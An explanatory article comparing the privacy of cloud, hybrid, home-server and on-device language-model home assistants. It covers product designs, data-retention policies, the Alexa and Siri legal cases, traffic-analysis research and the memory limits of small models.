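# On-device language models in smart homes and consumer robots: how their privacy compares with cloud assistants

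## What does it mean for a home assistant to run on the device?

A home assistant is software that answers or acts on requests, usually spoken, from people in a house. It plays music, sets timers, and controls lights, locks and heating. People use it through a smart speaker, a wall display, a phone or, more recently, a robot. Amazon's Alexa made these assistants common after 2014. For most of the years since, the speaker did little except pick up and play sound, while Amazon's computers processed the requests. Since 2025, the large makers have rebuilt their assistants around language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue any text they receive in a fitting way. Meanwhile, small language models, with up to about ten billion adjustable numbers or "parameters", have become good enough to run on hardware a household can buy.

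A buyer in late 2026 has some choice about where the model runs, and makers advertise that choice as a matter of privacy. They usually call an assistant "on-device" when the phone, speaker, hub or robot runs the model, so the request need not leave it. The term is ambiguous because an assistant is a chain of several programs, each of which can run in a different place.

### One command, stage by stage

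Suppose someone walks into the kitchen, speaks the assistant's name and adds, "It's dark in the kitchen."

The assistant's name is its wake word, the phrase after which it starts recording a request. A small program continuously compares incoming sound with that phrase. In commercial speakers, this program runs on the device even when everything else runs in the cloud, because sending a full day of sound from every speaker to a data centre would be expensive and hard to justify. Home-built systems sometimes run this program on another computer in the house, in which case the microphone constantly streams sound across the home network.

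Next comes speech recognition, which turns the recording into text. It can run on the device, on a home server or on a company's servers. Popular AI (2026), in *How to build a private Alexa alternative with Home Assistant*, describes a version that stays in the house. Home Assistant is open-source software for controlling smart-home devices, and the guide pairs it with Whisper, a speech recogniser that anyone can download. By the published timings that Popular AI cites, Whisper needs about eight seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, and less than one second on a small Intel desktop machine. A lighter program called Speech-to-Phrase runs much faster on weak hardware, but it recognises only a fixed set of command patterns. "Turn off the kitchen lights" would get through it. A remark about the dark would not, and a language model further down the chain would have nothing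 to work on. (Some newer models take sound directly and skip the separate recogniser. With those, the recording itself has to go wherever the model is.)

The language model is needed here because the remark names no device and gives no order. In the Home Assistant setup, a simpler program first tries to match the text against commands it already has. The text goes to a language model only if this fails. In the guide, that model is Qwen3 8B, running on a computer in the same house through a program called Ollama. To pick out the right lamp, the model also needs the names of the devices in the home, usually their current states, and a list of actions it may request. Using a technique developers call tool calling, it then outputs a structured instruction to switch on the kitchen light. A cloud model needs the same information, so some description of the home has to be sent with the request or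 already be stored on the company's servers.

To control a device such as a lamp, a hub can send the instruction straight to it over the home's own network. Matter, a shared standard for smart-home devices, exists partly to make this possible across brands. Many cheaper devices instead receive instructions through their maker's servers. Even if the language model runs entirely at home, the instructions sent to a lamp maker's servers can therefore reveal when somebody enters the kitchen.

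Last, a speech synthesiser reads out the reply. Home Assistant users can run one called Piper locally, while a cloud assistant typically sends finished audio back to the speaker. A reply that mentions tomorrow's hospital appointment is as sensitive as anything handled in the earlier steps, though one like "The kitchen light is on" reveals little.

### Four arrangements

In a **cloud assistant**, speech recognition or the language model runs on a company's servers. The device detects the wake word, records the request, sends it to the servers, and plays the answer.

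With an **on-device** assistant, the product in the room does all the processing. Few household products can run a language model this way, because a useful model needs more memory than most speakers have. One attempt is the HomeAgent, a hub with a built-in language model from the Chinese electronics brand UGREEN. Kasiya (2026), in *UGREEN's New Local AI Hub Wants To Keep Your Smart Home Data*, lists 16 gigabytes of memory, a processor for running AI models, and a retail price starting at $1,799. UGREEN is crowdfunding the hub and expects to start shipping it in late January 2027, so people outside the company have had little chance to test its privacy claims on a finished unit.

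In a **home server** arrangement, the model runs on another machine in the same house. The microphone can then be cheap, and the computer can be as powerful as the owner can afford. Requests leave the device but stay on the home network. The term "local processing" covers both this arrangement and the on-device one.

A **hybrid assistant** answers some requests locally and sends others to servers, a step called fallback. The idea is older than the current models. Apple (2025) wrote that its earlier Siri did as much as possible on the device but needed real-time input from Apple's servers for certain features.

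Apple has described how it decides where to process a request in two ways that don't quite match. Its support pages say that its models run entirely on the device "when possible" and that complex requests go to Private Cloud Compute, its system of specially secured servers. Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) reports that Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, described the goal at a June 2026 event as to "match every user request to the model that provides the best response" with the least delay. Under the support-page rule, a request leaves the device only if the local model can't handle it, whereas under Subramanya's it might also leave because a server would do somewhat better. The two rules may agree on most requests, but users can't tell from either one where a particular request will be processed.

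### When "on-device" describes one stage

HomeView, a seven-inch smart display that Apple put on sale on 13 November 2026, is a good example because its on-device processing is unusually thorough. Its camera and microphone work in the background so that it can recognise up to six people by face and voice. The display processes that stream in what Apple calls Secure Exclaves, which run on its own chip under a separate operating system. The exclaves reduce the stream to simple signals, such as the fact that an enrolled user has appeared, and then discard the raw sound and video (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data*). Apple says that the main operating system, apps and the company itself have no access to what is inside. The protection also covers the wake word, and Apple says that the work strengthens "Hey Siri" detection (quoted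 in Tsai, 2026, *Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing*).

All of that applies before anyone makes a request. Pogorelec also describes an active mode, in which the full sensor data can pass to the main operating system once an indicator light has been on long enough for people to notice. A spoken request presumably needs this mode, since the rest of the assistant has to receive the words. After that, the exclaves no longer determine whether the data stays on the device. Apple (2026) describes the new assistant, Siri AI, as using models that run both on the device and on Private Cloud Compute. So HomeView's face recognition can be processed entirely on the device even if the spoken sentence about the dark kitchen is not.

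It is less clear where the language model runs for Apple's small speaker, the HomePod mini 2. It seems unlikely to run in the speaker itself, although Deutscher (2026), in *Apple debuts new smart home devices, partner-developed hardware*, writes that the speaker's S10 chip runs Siri. The speaker has 2 gigabytes of memory, according to Bergmann (2026), in *HomePod mini 2*, and the Qwen3 8B file alone is about 5.2 gigabytes. Siri AI reached the speaker only in a test release at the start of December, and Levytam (2026), in *HomePod mini 2 Gains Siri AI in Latest Developer Betas*, reports that it works only alongside a compatible iPhone or iPad. Most likely, the speaker handles the wake word and the sound while a phone, a tablet or Apple's servers run the larger models. But Apple could also fit a much smaller model into the speaker for simple requests, and the need for a phone might have more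 to do with accounts and personal data than with computing power.

Kasiya writes that UGREEN's HomeAgent can run routines across cameras, locks and lights "without sending a single command to the cloud". That claim covers only commands. The hub could still send usage reports to UGREEN or download new software from the company while every command stayed in the house.

### The data and the people who might see it

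The spoken words are only part of what an assistant handles. The kinds of data that matter in a home are these:

- Audio: the recording itself, which carries the speaker's voice, mood and accent, and whoever else was talking in the room.
- Transcripts: the text of requests and replies. They are much smaller than audio and far easier to search.
- Device states: whether the light is on, the door locked, the heating up. One reading means little, but a month of them shows when the household sleeps and when the house is empty.
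- Camera images, along with text that software derives from them. Apple's Home app now writes descriptions of recorded clips and lets people search them in ordinary language, and Cult of Mac reports that this processing happens both on the device and in Private Cloud Compute.
- Floor maps, which robots build in order to find their way around.
- Stored memories: facts that an assistant keeps from one conversation to the next, or draws from elsewhere. HomeView, as KSL's *Apple's HomeView brings personalized Siri to smart home* (2026) describes it, uses data from its owner's iPhone to make Siri more personal.
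- Inferences about people, such as that someone is ill, away or newly living there.
- Telemetry: data about its state, use or surroundings that a device reports to its maker without asking each time.

Inferences are the easiest of these to overlook, because they can remain after the data they came from is deleted. HomeView's exclaves discard the video, but the remaining signal that a particular person is in front of the display still reveals that the person is at home. Apple's design passes that signal to the display's own operating system, which exposes far less than uploading video would.

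The most obvious party that might see this data is the provider, the company that runs the assistant. A provider may promise not to exploit recordings but still employ staff or contractors who listen to some of them to check quality. It may also rent other companies' machines. Apple's most demanding requests now run on Google's cloud systems with NVIDIA chips, according to an Apple statement that Willison quotes, though Apple says its own protections apply there too. Hackers might break into a server or the device at home. Network observers, such as the household's internet provider, normally can't read encrypted traffic, but they can see when a device communicates, with whom and how much. Advertisers may buy data or receive it from a provider that runs an advertising business. The state can demand records from a company or seize a device from a house.

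Discussions of cloud privacy tend to leave out the other people in the home. Partners, children, lodgers and guests may share one microphone and one screen. Charlton (2026) reports in *HomeView Touts These 5 Privacy Features* that the display keeps each recognised person's content private, while shared photo albums and music can stay open to the whole household, including guests. Running the language model on the device instead of in a data centre does not hide a teenager's requests from a parent who can open the request history.

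The privacy of each arrangement depends on who can see which data, for how long, and what limits their access. Data and parties combine in too many ways for the single label "private" to be useful.

Privacy depends largely on what stops a company from getting or using a person's data. Sometimes it is the company's own policy. Apple wrote in January 2025 that it kept no audio of Siri requests unless the user opted in, and users had to take its word for that. Sometimes there is a technical check as well. Apple writes that before a device sends a request to Private Cloud Compute, it checks a public log of the software those servers run, and it sends nothing if the entries don't match. The strongest protection is to keep the data from reaching the company at all, because that works even if the company changes its policy or loses control of its servers.

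Who can read the transcript of "It's dark in the kitchen", and for how long, depends on where the assistant processes it. If Home Assistant and its model run on a computer in the home, no assistant company receives the text. Whoever administers that computer may be able to read it for as long as the logs exist, with only passwords and personal restraint to prevent it. If a hybrid assistant sends the request to Private Cloud Compute, the text leaves the house, but Apple says that its servers use the text only to fulfil the request and then delete it, and that its staff cannot access it.

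### The main products in late 2026

The table sorts five products by where their language model runs. The entries for Alexa+ and Gemini for Home describe the services as Amazon and Google launched them in 2025. The robot entry describes a common design, since designs vary widely between makers.

| Product | Arrangement | Runs in the home | Runs on servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ (Amazon) | Cloud | Wake word, some device control | Speech recognition, language model |
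| Gemini for Home (Google) | Cloud | Wake word, some device control | Language model and, as a rule, speech recognition |
| Siri AI on HomeView (Apple) | Hybrid | Wake word, face and voice recognition, probably simpler requests | Harder requests, on Private Cloud Compute |
| Home Assistant with a local model | Home server | All five stages, if the owner sets them up that way | Nothing, unless a connected device depends on its maker's cloud |
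| Home robot | Usually hybrid | Balance, movement, obstacle avoidance | Often language and planning; some makers also use remote human operators |

The HomeView entry is partly an inference. Apple describes how its AI features in general divide work between device and server, but HomeView may send a larger or smaller share of requests to servers than an iPhone does. Apple's product page for HomeView says that "usage limits may apply" to Siri AI. This is a small hint that some requests go to servers, because a company has little reason to limit the use of a model that runs on the customer's own hardware.

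Home Assistant's place in the table depends on how its owner sets it up. The software can use a cloud model instead of a local one, and an owner who gets tired of slow or clumsy answers can switch in a few minutes through the settings, with no visible change to the microphone in the kitchen.

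## What do cloud assistants expose, and how much of that does local processing prevent?

With a cloud assistant, the provider receives the words of every request and usually keeps some record of them. The table below shows how Amazon, Google and Apple differ in what they keep and for how long. It is based on Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, Google's privacy pages for its home devices, and Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*. Apple's document dates from February 2026, before Siri AI, and Apple has separate terms for its Private Cloud Compute servers.

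| | Alexa (Amazon) | Gemini for Home (Google) | Siri (Apple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Amazon keeps them unless the user chooses otherwise | Google keeps them only if the user opts in | Apple keeps them only if the user opts in |
| Transcripts | They stay until the user deletes them or sets a limit of 3 or 18 months | 18 months by default | Up to two years |
| Link to the user | Amazon account | Google account, for voices it recognises | Random identifier that changes several times an hour |
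| Human review | A very small sample | Some transcripts, without identifying details | Some transcripts |
| Training of models | Yes | Yes, while the history setting is on | Yes, from transcripts |
| Advertising | Requests can shape ads unless the user opts out | No ads based on requests | No marketing profile |

### What stays on the servers

Apple promised in January 2025 that it keeps no audio by default, but it may still keep transcripts. Under the February 2026 terms, it may hold them for longer than Google does by default and use them to tune its speech and search models. It may keep the few that its reviewers have read for even longer. The changing identifier helps, because nobody holding the archive could simply look up one customer's requests, but a transcript that includes a name or street address can still identify someone. The device may also send Apple the names of a user's home,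 accessories and shared home members to help Siri recognise them in speech.

Requests sent to Private Cloud Compute leave less data with Apple, which says it doesn't keep them. Its September 2026 terms allow it to collect only details such as the approximate size of the request and the answer, the feature involved and the processing time. It isn't obvious to a user which set of terms governs an ordinary request to Siri AI, such as one about a lamp.

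Amazon keeps the most data. It offers automatic deletion as an option, so it presumably builds up an archive for any customer who never opens the privacy settings. *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* lists records that Amazon may keep even after a customer deletes that archive, including the actions Alexa took, products the customer searched for and remembered preferences. Amazon may also keep using systems that it trained on the deleted data.

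Some of the data also goes to other companies. Outside developers can offer Alexa services, which Amazon calls skills, and may receive the text of a request but not the recording. Deleting a transcript at Amazon doesn't delete a developer's copy. Alexa+ can share more than the request. In Amazon's example, a customer asks a music service for a holiday playlist, and Alexa passes on information from earlier conversations about snorkelling gear and beach destinations.

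Some Echo speakers have a feature called Local Voice Control, which lets them control lights and plugs without an internet connection. The speaker still sends the recording of the request to Amazon once the connection returns, so running the command locally gives the household almost no extra privacy.

Google gives users more control over how long it keeps requests. Turning off the Home History setting cuts storage from 18 months to at most 24 hours. While the setting is on, Google uses requests to improve its services and train generative models, according to its *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*. Google says it doesn't train its models on requests from guests it can't identify, though it temporarily stores transcripts of those requests.

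Different rules apply to someone who controls the same lights through the Gemini app on a phone. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) sets a minimum retention period of 72 hours instead of 24. It also lets Google keep human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

### The Alexa children's case

In May 2023, the US Department of Justice sued Amazon over its handling of children's data, on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, according to the department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023). Each profile held the child's name, birth date and gender, and by default Amazon kept the child's recordings and transcripts indefinitely.

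The government also alleged that deletion didn't work as parents would expect. Until mid-2019, when a parent deleted a recording, both the play button and the text disappeared from the screen, but Amazon deleted only the audio. It kept the transcript and went on using transcripts to improve Alexa. The FTC pointed out that children's speech differs from adults', which made the recordings valuable for training.

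Amazon also failed to delete some location data from the Alexa app on request, including adults' data. It found the problem in February 2018, marked it as fixed in October, discovered the following April that it wasn't, and was still finding deletion errors in early 2022.

One government allegation was that between August 2018 and September 2019, some 30,000 Amazon employees could access Alexa users' voice recordings, though about half of them had no business need to. Amazon's own rules forbade such broad access. The government did not allege that all these employees listened to recordings.

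In July 2023, a federal court entered an agreed order requiring Amazon to pay a $25 million civil penalty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. Amazon also had to delete child profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent asked to keep them, and honour later deletion requests. Amazon denied breaking the law, and because it settled, no court tried the allegations. The penalty equals about 35 minutes of Amazon's revenue, based on the annual figure of more than $380 billion in the complaint.

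The U.S. Department of Justice also argued that customers had "no way of determining" whether Amazon had carried out their deletion requests. This is harder to fix than any single error, because customers can see an entry disappear but cannot inspect Amazon's servers.

### The Siri settlement

*Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025) concerned recordings that users never meant to make. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval to a $95 million settlement. It covers people in the United States whose private conversations Apple obtained, or shared with others, because Siri switched on by mistake between September 2014 and the end of 2024. The devices include iPhones, watches and HomePod speakers.

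The plaintiffs claimed that Apple gave the recordings to outside contractors, who reviewed them to improve Siri, and that it shared data with advertisers, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025). Apple admitted no wrongdoing.

The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the advertising claim, which the settlement did not establish. The first claim rested on whistleblower accounts, according to *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*, an article by Lowey, one of the law firms that brought the case. Apple suspended its review programme in 2019, and later made audio storage optional and brought the listening in-house. Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated October 2026, still allows only Apple employees to review audio, and only from users who opt in.

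The plaintiffs' lawyers had estimated that Apple might owe about $1.5 billion if it lost at trial (Fortune, 2025). Payments began in January 2026 (TechRepublic, *$95M Payout*) and came to about $8.02 per device, for at most five devices (iDrop News, *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving*).

### How often do speakers record by mistake?

The best-known measurements of false activations, when a speaker activates though nobody has said the wake word, predate language-model assistants. In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun, Mandalari and colleagues played 134 hours of television programmes to several popular speakers and repeated the test. The worst rate they reported was 0.95 false activations an hour, which would be about 27 a week for a household that leaves the television on for four hours a day. Most households would get fewer. For some devices, one in ten false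 activations lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to catch a few sentences.

*Unacceptable, Where Is My Privacy?* (Schönherr, Golla, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 1,000 sound sequences that could trigger an assistant by accident, including the word "unacceptable", which could wake Alexa.

The old rates don't apply to current products, and it's hard to say whether the problem has improved or worsened. Makers have kept improving their detectors. Amazon checks each apparent wake word a second time on its servers and stops the recording if the check fails, although some audio has left the house by then. But the new assistants encourage conversation. Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode for people who join Alexa+, so they can keep talking without repeating the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may mistake a remark to someone else in the room for another request. Google's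 conversational mode also keeps the microphone active for a short time after an exchange. A count of false wake words would not include these recordings.

If an assistant runs on a home server, recordings triggered by mistake go to a computer in the house. Running the assistant locally doesn't make its wake-word detector any more accurate.

### Do requests turn into advertising?

Another study from before the current assistants, *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Bahrami, Trimananda and colleagues, 2023), tested whether Echo activity affects ad targeting. The researchers created artificial users with different interests and had each one use Echo skills that matched its interest. They then had these users visit websites and recorded how much advertisers bid to show them ads. Some bids were as much as 30 times higher than those for a comparison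 user without such a history. The researchers also found that Amazon had inferred interests from the Echo activity and used them to target ads.

The experiment is good evidence that using an Echo affected advertising, because the artificial users had no other activity that could explain the difference. It is weaker evidence about how outside advertisers learned of the users' interests, because the researchers couldn't see inside Amazon's systems, and it did not show that advertisers received recordings.

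Amazon now says fairly openly that someone who asks Alexa for recipe ideas might see ads for cooking products, and it offers a setting to turn off such targeting. It also sells sponsored entertainment tiles shown to Alexa+ users on Echo Show displays. Google has moved the other way and says it doesn't use interactions with Gemini for Home to show ads. In its home privacy commitment, however, Google still reserves the right to use the text of requests to the older Google Assistant for this purpose.

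That restriction is a policy that Google could change. For the Gemini phone app, which has the same rule, Google says it will clearly communicate any change. A warning would let people stop using the service, but it might leave unclear what happens to transcripts already stored there.

### What local processing takes away from each party

Most of these problems depend on a company keeping a central store of requests. Employees with too much access, a thief using an employee's password, and an investigator with a court order can all get requests from that store. If the requests stay in the home, each of these people has to get them from one house at a time.

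For the provider, full local processing removes the requests themselves. The company has nothing to review or train on, and can't decide next year to put old transcripts to a new use. The customer doesn't have to trust a deletion button either, at least as far as the provider is concerned. (The household still has to delete its own logs, and local storage brings risks of its own.)

Local processing mainly changes how much data a criminal can get from one break-in. Breaking into a large provider could expose the requests of millions of people. A typical home server may well be easier to break into, but it holds only one household's records. A group looking for data to sell in bulk would generally prefer the provider, though an attacker interested in one family might prefer the home server.

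Local processing makes it harder for the state to access a household's data secretly. Google notes that its privacy commitments for the home don't affect when it may share information for legal reasons, but a company can only hand over what it has. If the transcripts exist only on a machine in the home, police generally have to seize the machine or get someone in the house to cooperate, and the household will usually know about it.

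Local processing stops advertisers from learning about people through their requests to the assistant, but advertisers still have plenty of other sources of data. A couple who ask a local assistant about prams and then shop for one online will probably still see ads for prams.

### What an observer can learn from encrypted traffic

Encryption stops an internet provider from reading a request, but the provider can still see patterns in the traffic. *Whisper Leak*, a 2025 paper by the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or, showed how much these patterns can reveal about a conversation with a cloud language model.

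The attack works because a model generates its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and many services send these out as soon as they are ready. Encryption scrambles the contents of each packet but largely preserves its length. Someone watching the connection can therefore see the size of each packet and the time between packets. Answers on the same topic tend to produce similar series of sizes and timings. McDonald and Bar Or collected many such series from questions about a chosen topic, such as money laundering, and from unrelated questions, then trained a program to tell the two groups apart.

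They tested 28 models from major providers, and for many of them the program distinguished conversations on the target topic from others almost perfectly. They then considered a more realistic case, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic. For many models, the program could be tuned so that every conversation it flagged was on the target topic, but it then found only 5% to 20% of those conversations. Missing so many would be a serious flaw in a tool for following one person, but it matters less to a government that wants a list of people who have asked about a forbidden subject.

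For this attack, the observer has to choose topics in advance and collect examples from the same model, and learns only the topic, not the words. A smart speaker also often receives its answer as finished audio instead of streamed text, so the 2025 figures don't apply to it directly. But an earlier study of smart speakers, *I Can Hear Your Alexa* (2019) by Kennedy, Li, Wang and colleagues, identified about a third of voice commands from encrypted traffic. Random guessing among the 100 possible commands would have been right 1% of the time.

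If the model runs on the device, it exchanges no traffic with a server for anyone to analyse. If it runs on a home server, the packets still cross the home network, so a lodger on the same Wi-Fi could in principle study them, but the internet provider can't. Any lamp or lock that sends data to its manufacturer still produces traffic, whichever assistant controls it.

### One household's week

Take an invented couple who make the following requests in a single week:

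- Every weekday at about 6:15: "Turn on the kitchen light."
- Most nights at about 10:50: "Lock the front door and turn everything off."
- Tuesday: "Remind me about the antenatal clinic on Thursday at nine."
- Wednesday, at three in the morning: "Is heartburn normal at twelve weeks?"
- Thursday: "Order more paper towels."
- Friday: "Set the heating to away until Sunday night."

Anyone who reads all of this learns that one of the couple is almost certainly about three months pregnant, that the house will be empty at the weekend, and roughly when the couple sleep.

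The cloud column below is for a service like Alexa with its history left on. The local column is for an assistant that does all its processing in the house, controls the lights, lock and heating over the home network, and sends no usage reports. The local assistant can't order anything, so the couple buy the paper towels on a shop's website.

| Party | Cloud assistant | Fully local processing |
|---|---|---|
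| Provider | The pregnancy, the sleeping hours, the empty weekend and the order | Nothing from the requests |
| Provider's reviewers | Probably nothing; at worst a few requests, such as the clinic reminder | Nothing |
| Thief who breaks into the provider | Whatever the provider still stores, possibly years of requests | Nothing from the requests |
| Thief who breaks into the home server | No home server to attack, though a stolen account password could open the history | Everything in the server's logs |
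| Internet provider | When the couple talk to the assistant, so roughly when they are up; perhaps the kind of request | No assistant traffic, but other devices still show when people are home |
| Advertisers | An interest in household goods; possibly in pregnancy, depending on what the provider allows | What the couple reveal by shopping and browsing |
| The state | The stored requests, through a legal demand to the provider | The logs, by seizing the server |
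| Shop | The paper towels | The paper towels |
| Others in the house | Any history they can open in the app or on a display | Any history or logs they can open |

Local processing makes a large difference to the rows about the provider and almost none to the last two. How much it hides from other companies depends on what else the couple have bought. If the lock reports to its maker's servers, the maker can still tell when the couple go to bed and that the house was empty for the weekend, but it doesn't learn about the pregnancy, because the clinic reminder is never sent to the lock. Keeping the language model at home is therefore still useful in a house full of cloud-connected devices, because people's questions often reveal more about them than their use of those devices does.

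A single week also understates the difference. Eighteen months of history covers about 78 weeks, and could show that someone was pregnant and gave birth, or that a household went from two people to one.

### The case for the cloud

Large providers employ full-time security teams, which very few households have. When Amazon answered the FTC's claims, it pointed to continuing audits, strict internal controls and the settings it gives customers. A home server that hasn't been updated since it was set up two years ago may be storing the family's transcripts on software with well-known security flaws.

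The response to *Whisper Leak* shows how central control lets cloud providers protect many users at once. McDonald and Bar Or warned the providers before publishing, and several, including OpenAI and Microsoft, changed their services to disguise the length of what they send. Users didn't have to install anything or even know about the attack. The protection was only partial, because none of the defences the researchers tested removed the leak completely. Still, makers of home equipment couldn't count on every customer installing a fix so quickly.

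This defence works better against outsiders than against insiders such as the 30,000 employees in the Alexa case. A skilled security team also does not stop its own company from using transcripts for training or advertising. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to address these internal risks as well.

People who run their own servers tend to underrate deletion controls. A home server may keep its logs indefinitely because nobody has thought about them, whereas a Gemini for Home user who turns off Home History reduces the stored requests from about 550 days' worth to one day's worth. That removes most of what a thief or a court order could obtain, with far less effort than building a local system. But Google still receives each request, and the user relies on Google to delete it. Amazon keeps data longer, holding transcripts for 30 days after the last request in a conversation even for customers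 who choose to save no recordings. In March 2025 it also withdrew the option that had let some Echo speakers turn speech into text without sending the audio to Amazon.

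## How much can a local model do without the cloud?

The quality of a local model affects privacy as well as convenience. When the model gets a request wrong, the user may try a cloud model instead, or a hybrid assistant may send the request to one automatically. If the owner switches to a cloud assistant altogether, even the requests that the local model handled well leave the house.

Suppose a household makes 30 requests a day and its local model fails at 15% of them. If every failure goes to the cloud, a company receives about 1,600 requests a year instead of nearly 11,000. But those requests tend to be more revealing than the ones handled at home, because a small model will rarely fail at "Turn off the kitchen light" and is more likely to fail at "My mother comes home from hospital on Friday, so get the downstairs bedroom ready."

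### How much memory a model needs

A language model consists mostly of its parameters, and a computer normally holds all of them in memory while the model runs. The space they take up is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually release models with 16 bits per parameter. Quantisation stores the same parameters with fewer bits, which gives these sizes in gigabytes:

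| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 billion | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 8 billion | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 34 billion | 68 | 34 | 17 |
| 70 billion | 140 | 70 | 35 |

Real files are often somewhat larger because common "4-bit" formats keep some parts of the model at higher precision. The Qwen3 8B file in the Home Assistant setup is about 5.2 gigabytes, or roughly five bits per parameter.

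The model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text it is handling. LLaMA3-8B, which Meta released in 2024, needs about one gigabyte of this memory for 8,000 tokens, the most it can take in at once. A home assistant can use up those tokens quickly, since the list of devices, their current states and any earlier conversation all have to fit.

Memory also limits speed. The computer has to read nearly all the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. An ordinary desktop computer might read 50 gigabytes a second, so it could produce at most about three tokens a second from an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, and about twelve at 4 bits. A high-end graphics card reads memory about twenty times faster. In a household without such a card, quantisation can cut the assistant's response time from half a minute to seconds.

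Quantisation reduces a model's accuracy. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, while four bits can represent only 16, so the software has to round every parameter much more coarsely.

### Why Apple's small speaker needs a phone

Apple's HomePod Mini 2 speaker has 2 gigabytes of memory, according to MacRumors' *HomePod Mini 2's Amount of RAM Confirmed* (2026). Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features that includes Siri AI, has required at least 8 gigabytes on an iPhone since its launch, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 17's 8GB Limit Costs It These Two Siri AI Features* (2026).

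At 4 bits per parameter, 2 gigabytes of memory would hold at most 4 billion parameters, even with nothing else loaded. The speaker also has to run its operating system, play music and detect the wake word. If those took half the memory, a model of about 2 billion parameters would fill the rest and leave no working memory. Apple could probably fit a 1-billion-parameter model to handle timers and lights, but not the models it runs on phones.

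According to MacRumors' *HomePod mini 2: Everything We Know*, Siri AI on the speaker requires a connected device that supports Apple Intelligence "for processing power", so the requirement is probably not only about accounts and personal data. Apple says that requests such as reading out messages run on the iPhone and don't reveal their contents to Apple. However, once the home's owner has set up Siri AI, people without a compatible device can also ask it general questions. Either the owner's device or Apple's servers must be answering them, and the owner's phone can't easily do so when the owner is out. Pandey (2026), in *HomePod mini 2’s biggest missing feature finally arrives in beta*, expects a general release in December 2026, when households should be able to see how this works in practice.

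Phones have limits too. Apple's most advanced on-device model needs 12 gigabytes of memory, so the standard iPhone 17, with 8, can't run it. As TechRepublic's *iPhone 17 Siri AI Features Missing* explains, the model has to fit in memory alongside the operating system and any open apps. So far, Apple has named only two features that depend on this model, more expressive Siri voices and more accurate dictation. Accurate dictation matters because a language model can't do much with a sentence that the speech recogniser has garbled.

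### Training a small model to choose devices

*Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes HomeLLaMA, one of the more thorough attempts to make a small model good enough for the home. HomeLLaMA is built on LLaMA3-8B. The researchers first compared the unmodified LLaMA3-8B with GPT-4, a large cloud model from OpenAI, on a vague command. GPT-4's response included a wide range of relevant devices, whereas LLaMA3-8B's included only the lights and the music player. The researchers concluded that small models' main difficulty is connecting what a person wants with the devices that could help.

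Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task, seemed an obvious remedy. But when the researchers used commands that people had set up on an existing smart-home platform, the model improved by less than 10%. They then had GPT-4 create better examples:

1. The researchers picked 90 popular commands, ten for each of nine situations such as lighting and climate control.
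2. GPT-4 wrote new commands for other situations and reworded existing ones in different speaking styles. A filter removed any that were too similar to commands already in the collection.
3. GPT-4 then marked which of 39 common household devices each command might involve. This produced about 14,000 examples.
4. The researchers trained LLaMA3-8B on these examples for about eight hours on a single high-end graphics card.

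The training relied on a cloud model but did not require data from the homes where HomeLLaMA would later run. Once HomeLLaMA is installed, it first names every device on the standard list that could be relevant, then keeps only those the home has.

HomeLLaMA shows the user its plan before acting, and the user can accept, reject or correct it. If the user says "Brighten the bedroom" and HomeLLaMA proposes to turn on every light there, the user can reply that only the bedside lamp is needed, and the local model will try again. This takes the user a few extra seconds, but it keeps the failed request in the house. If the user rejects the plan, HomeLLaMA asks permission before consulting a cloud model.

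### What the device score measures

Huang and colleagues tested HomeLLaMA on 100 commands for which people had marked the relevant devices. They turned off cloud help and calculated a "device relevance score" for each answer:

score = (correct devices named − wrong devices named) ÷ all devices named

With 16-bit parameters, HomeLLaMA averaged 0.51 or 0.55, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in its answers. It did better than two other local assistants, built on Google's Gemma-7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, and about as well as a cloud assistant built on GPT-3.5. The assistants built on GPT-4 did better than HomeLLaMA.

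The formula ignores devices the model leaves out, which is a serious weakness. Suppose someone says, "Get the living room ready for a film," and the correct devices are the television, lights, blinds, speaker and heating.

| Devices in the answer | Correct | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All five, plus the coffee machine | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Television, lights, blinds and vacuum cleaner | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |

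Most people would prefer the second answer, but the first gets a perfect score even though it does almost nothing. LLaMA3-8B's original answer, with only lights and music, could also have scored 1. The score doesn't show whether training fixed the problem the researchers set out to fix.

In effect, the formula measures only what share of the named devices are correct. An average of 0.51 means about 76% were correct, and 0.55 means about 78%. Huang and colleagues may have calculated something slightly different, because they write that they adjusted the score to lie between −1 and 1, which would be unnecessary with the formula as printed.

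The test also covers only the plan, not the step that turns it into instructions for real devices, so a plan with the right devices could still set the heating to the wrong temperature.

### Speed, memory and users' opinions

The cloud assistants took about five seconds on average to produce a plan. HomeLLaMA took slightly longer, but its times varied less because they didn't depend on an internet connection or server load. Five seconds is a long time to wait for a light to turn on, and a voice assistant would need extra time for speech recognition.

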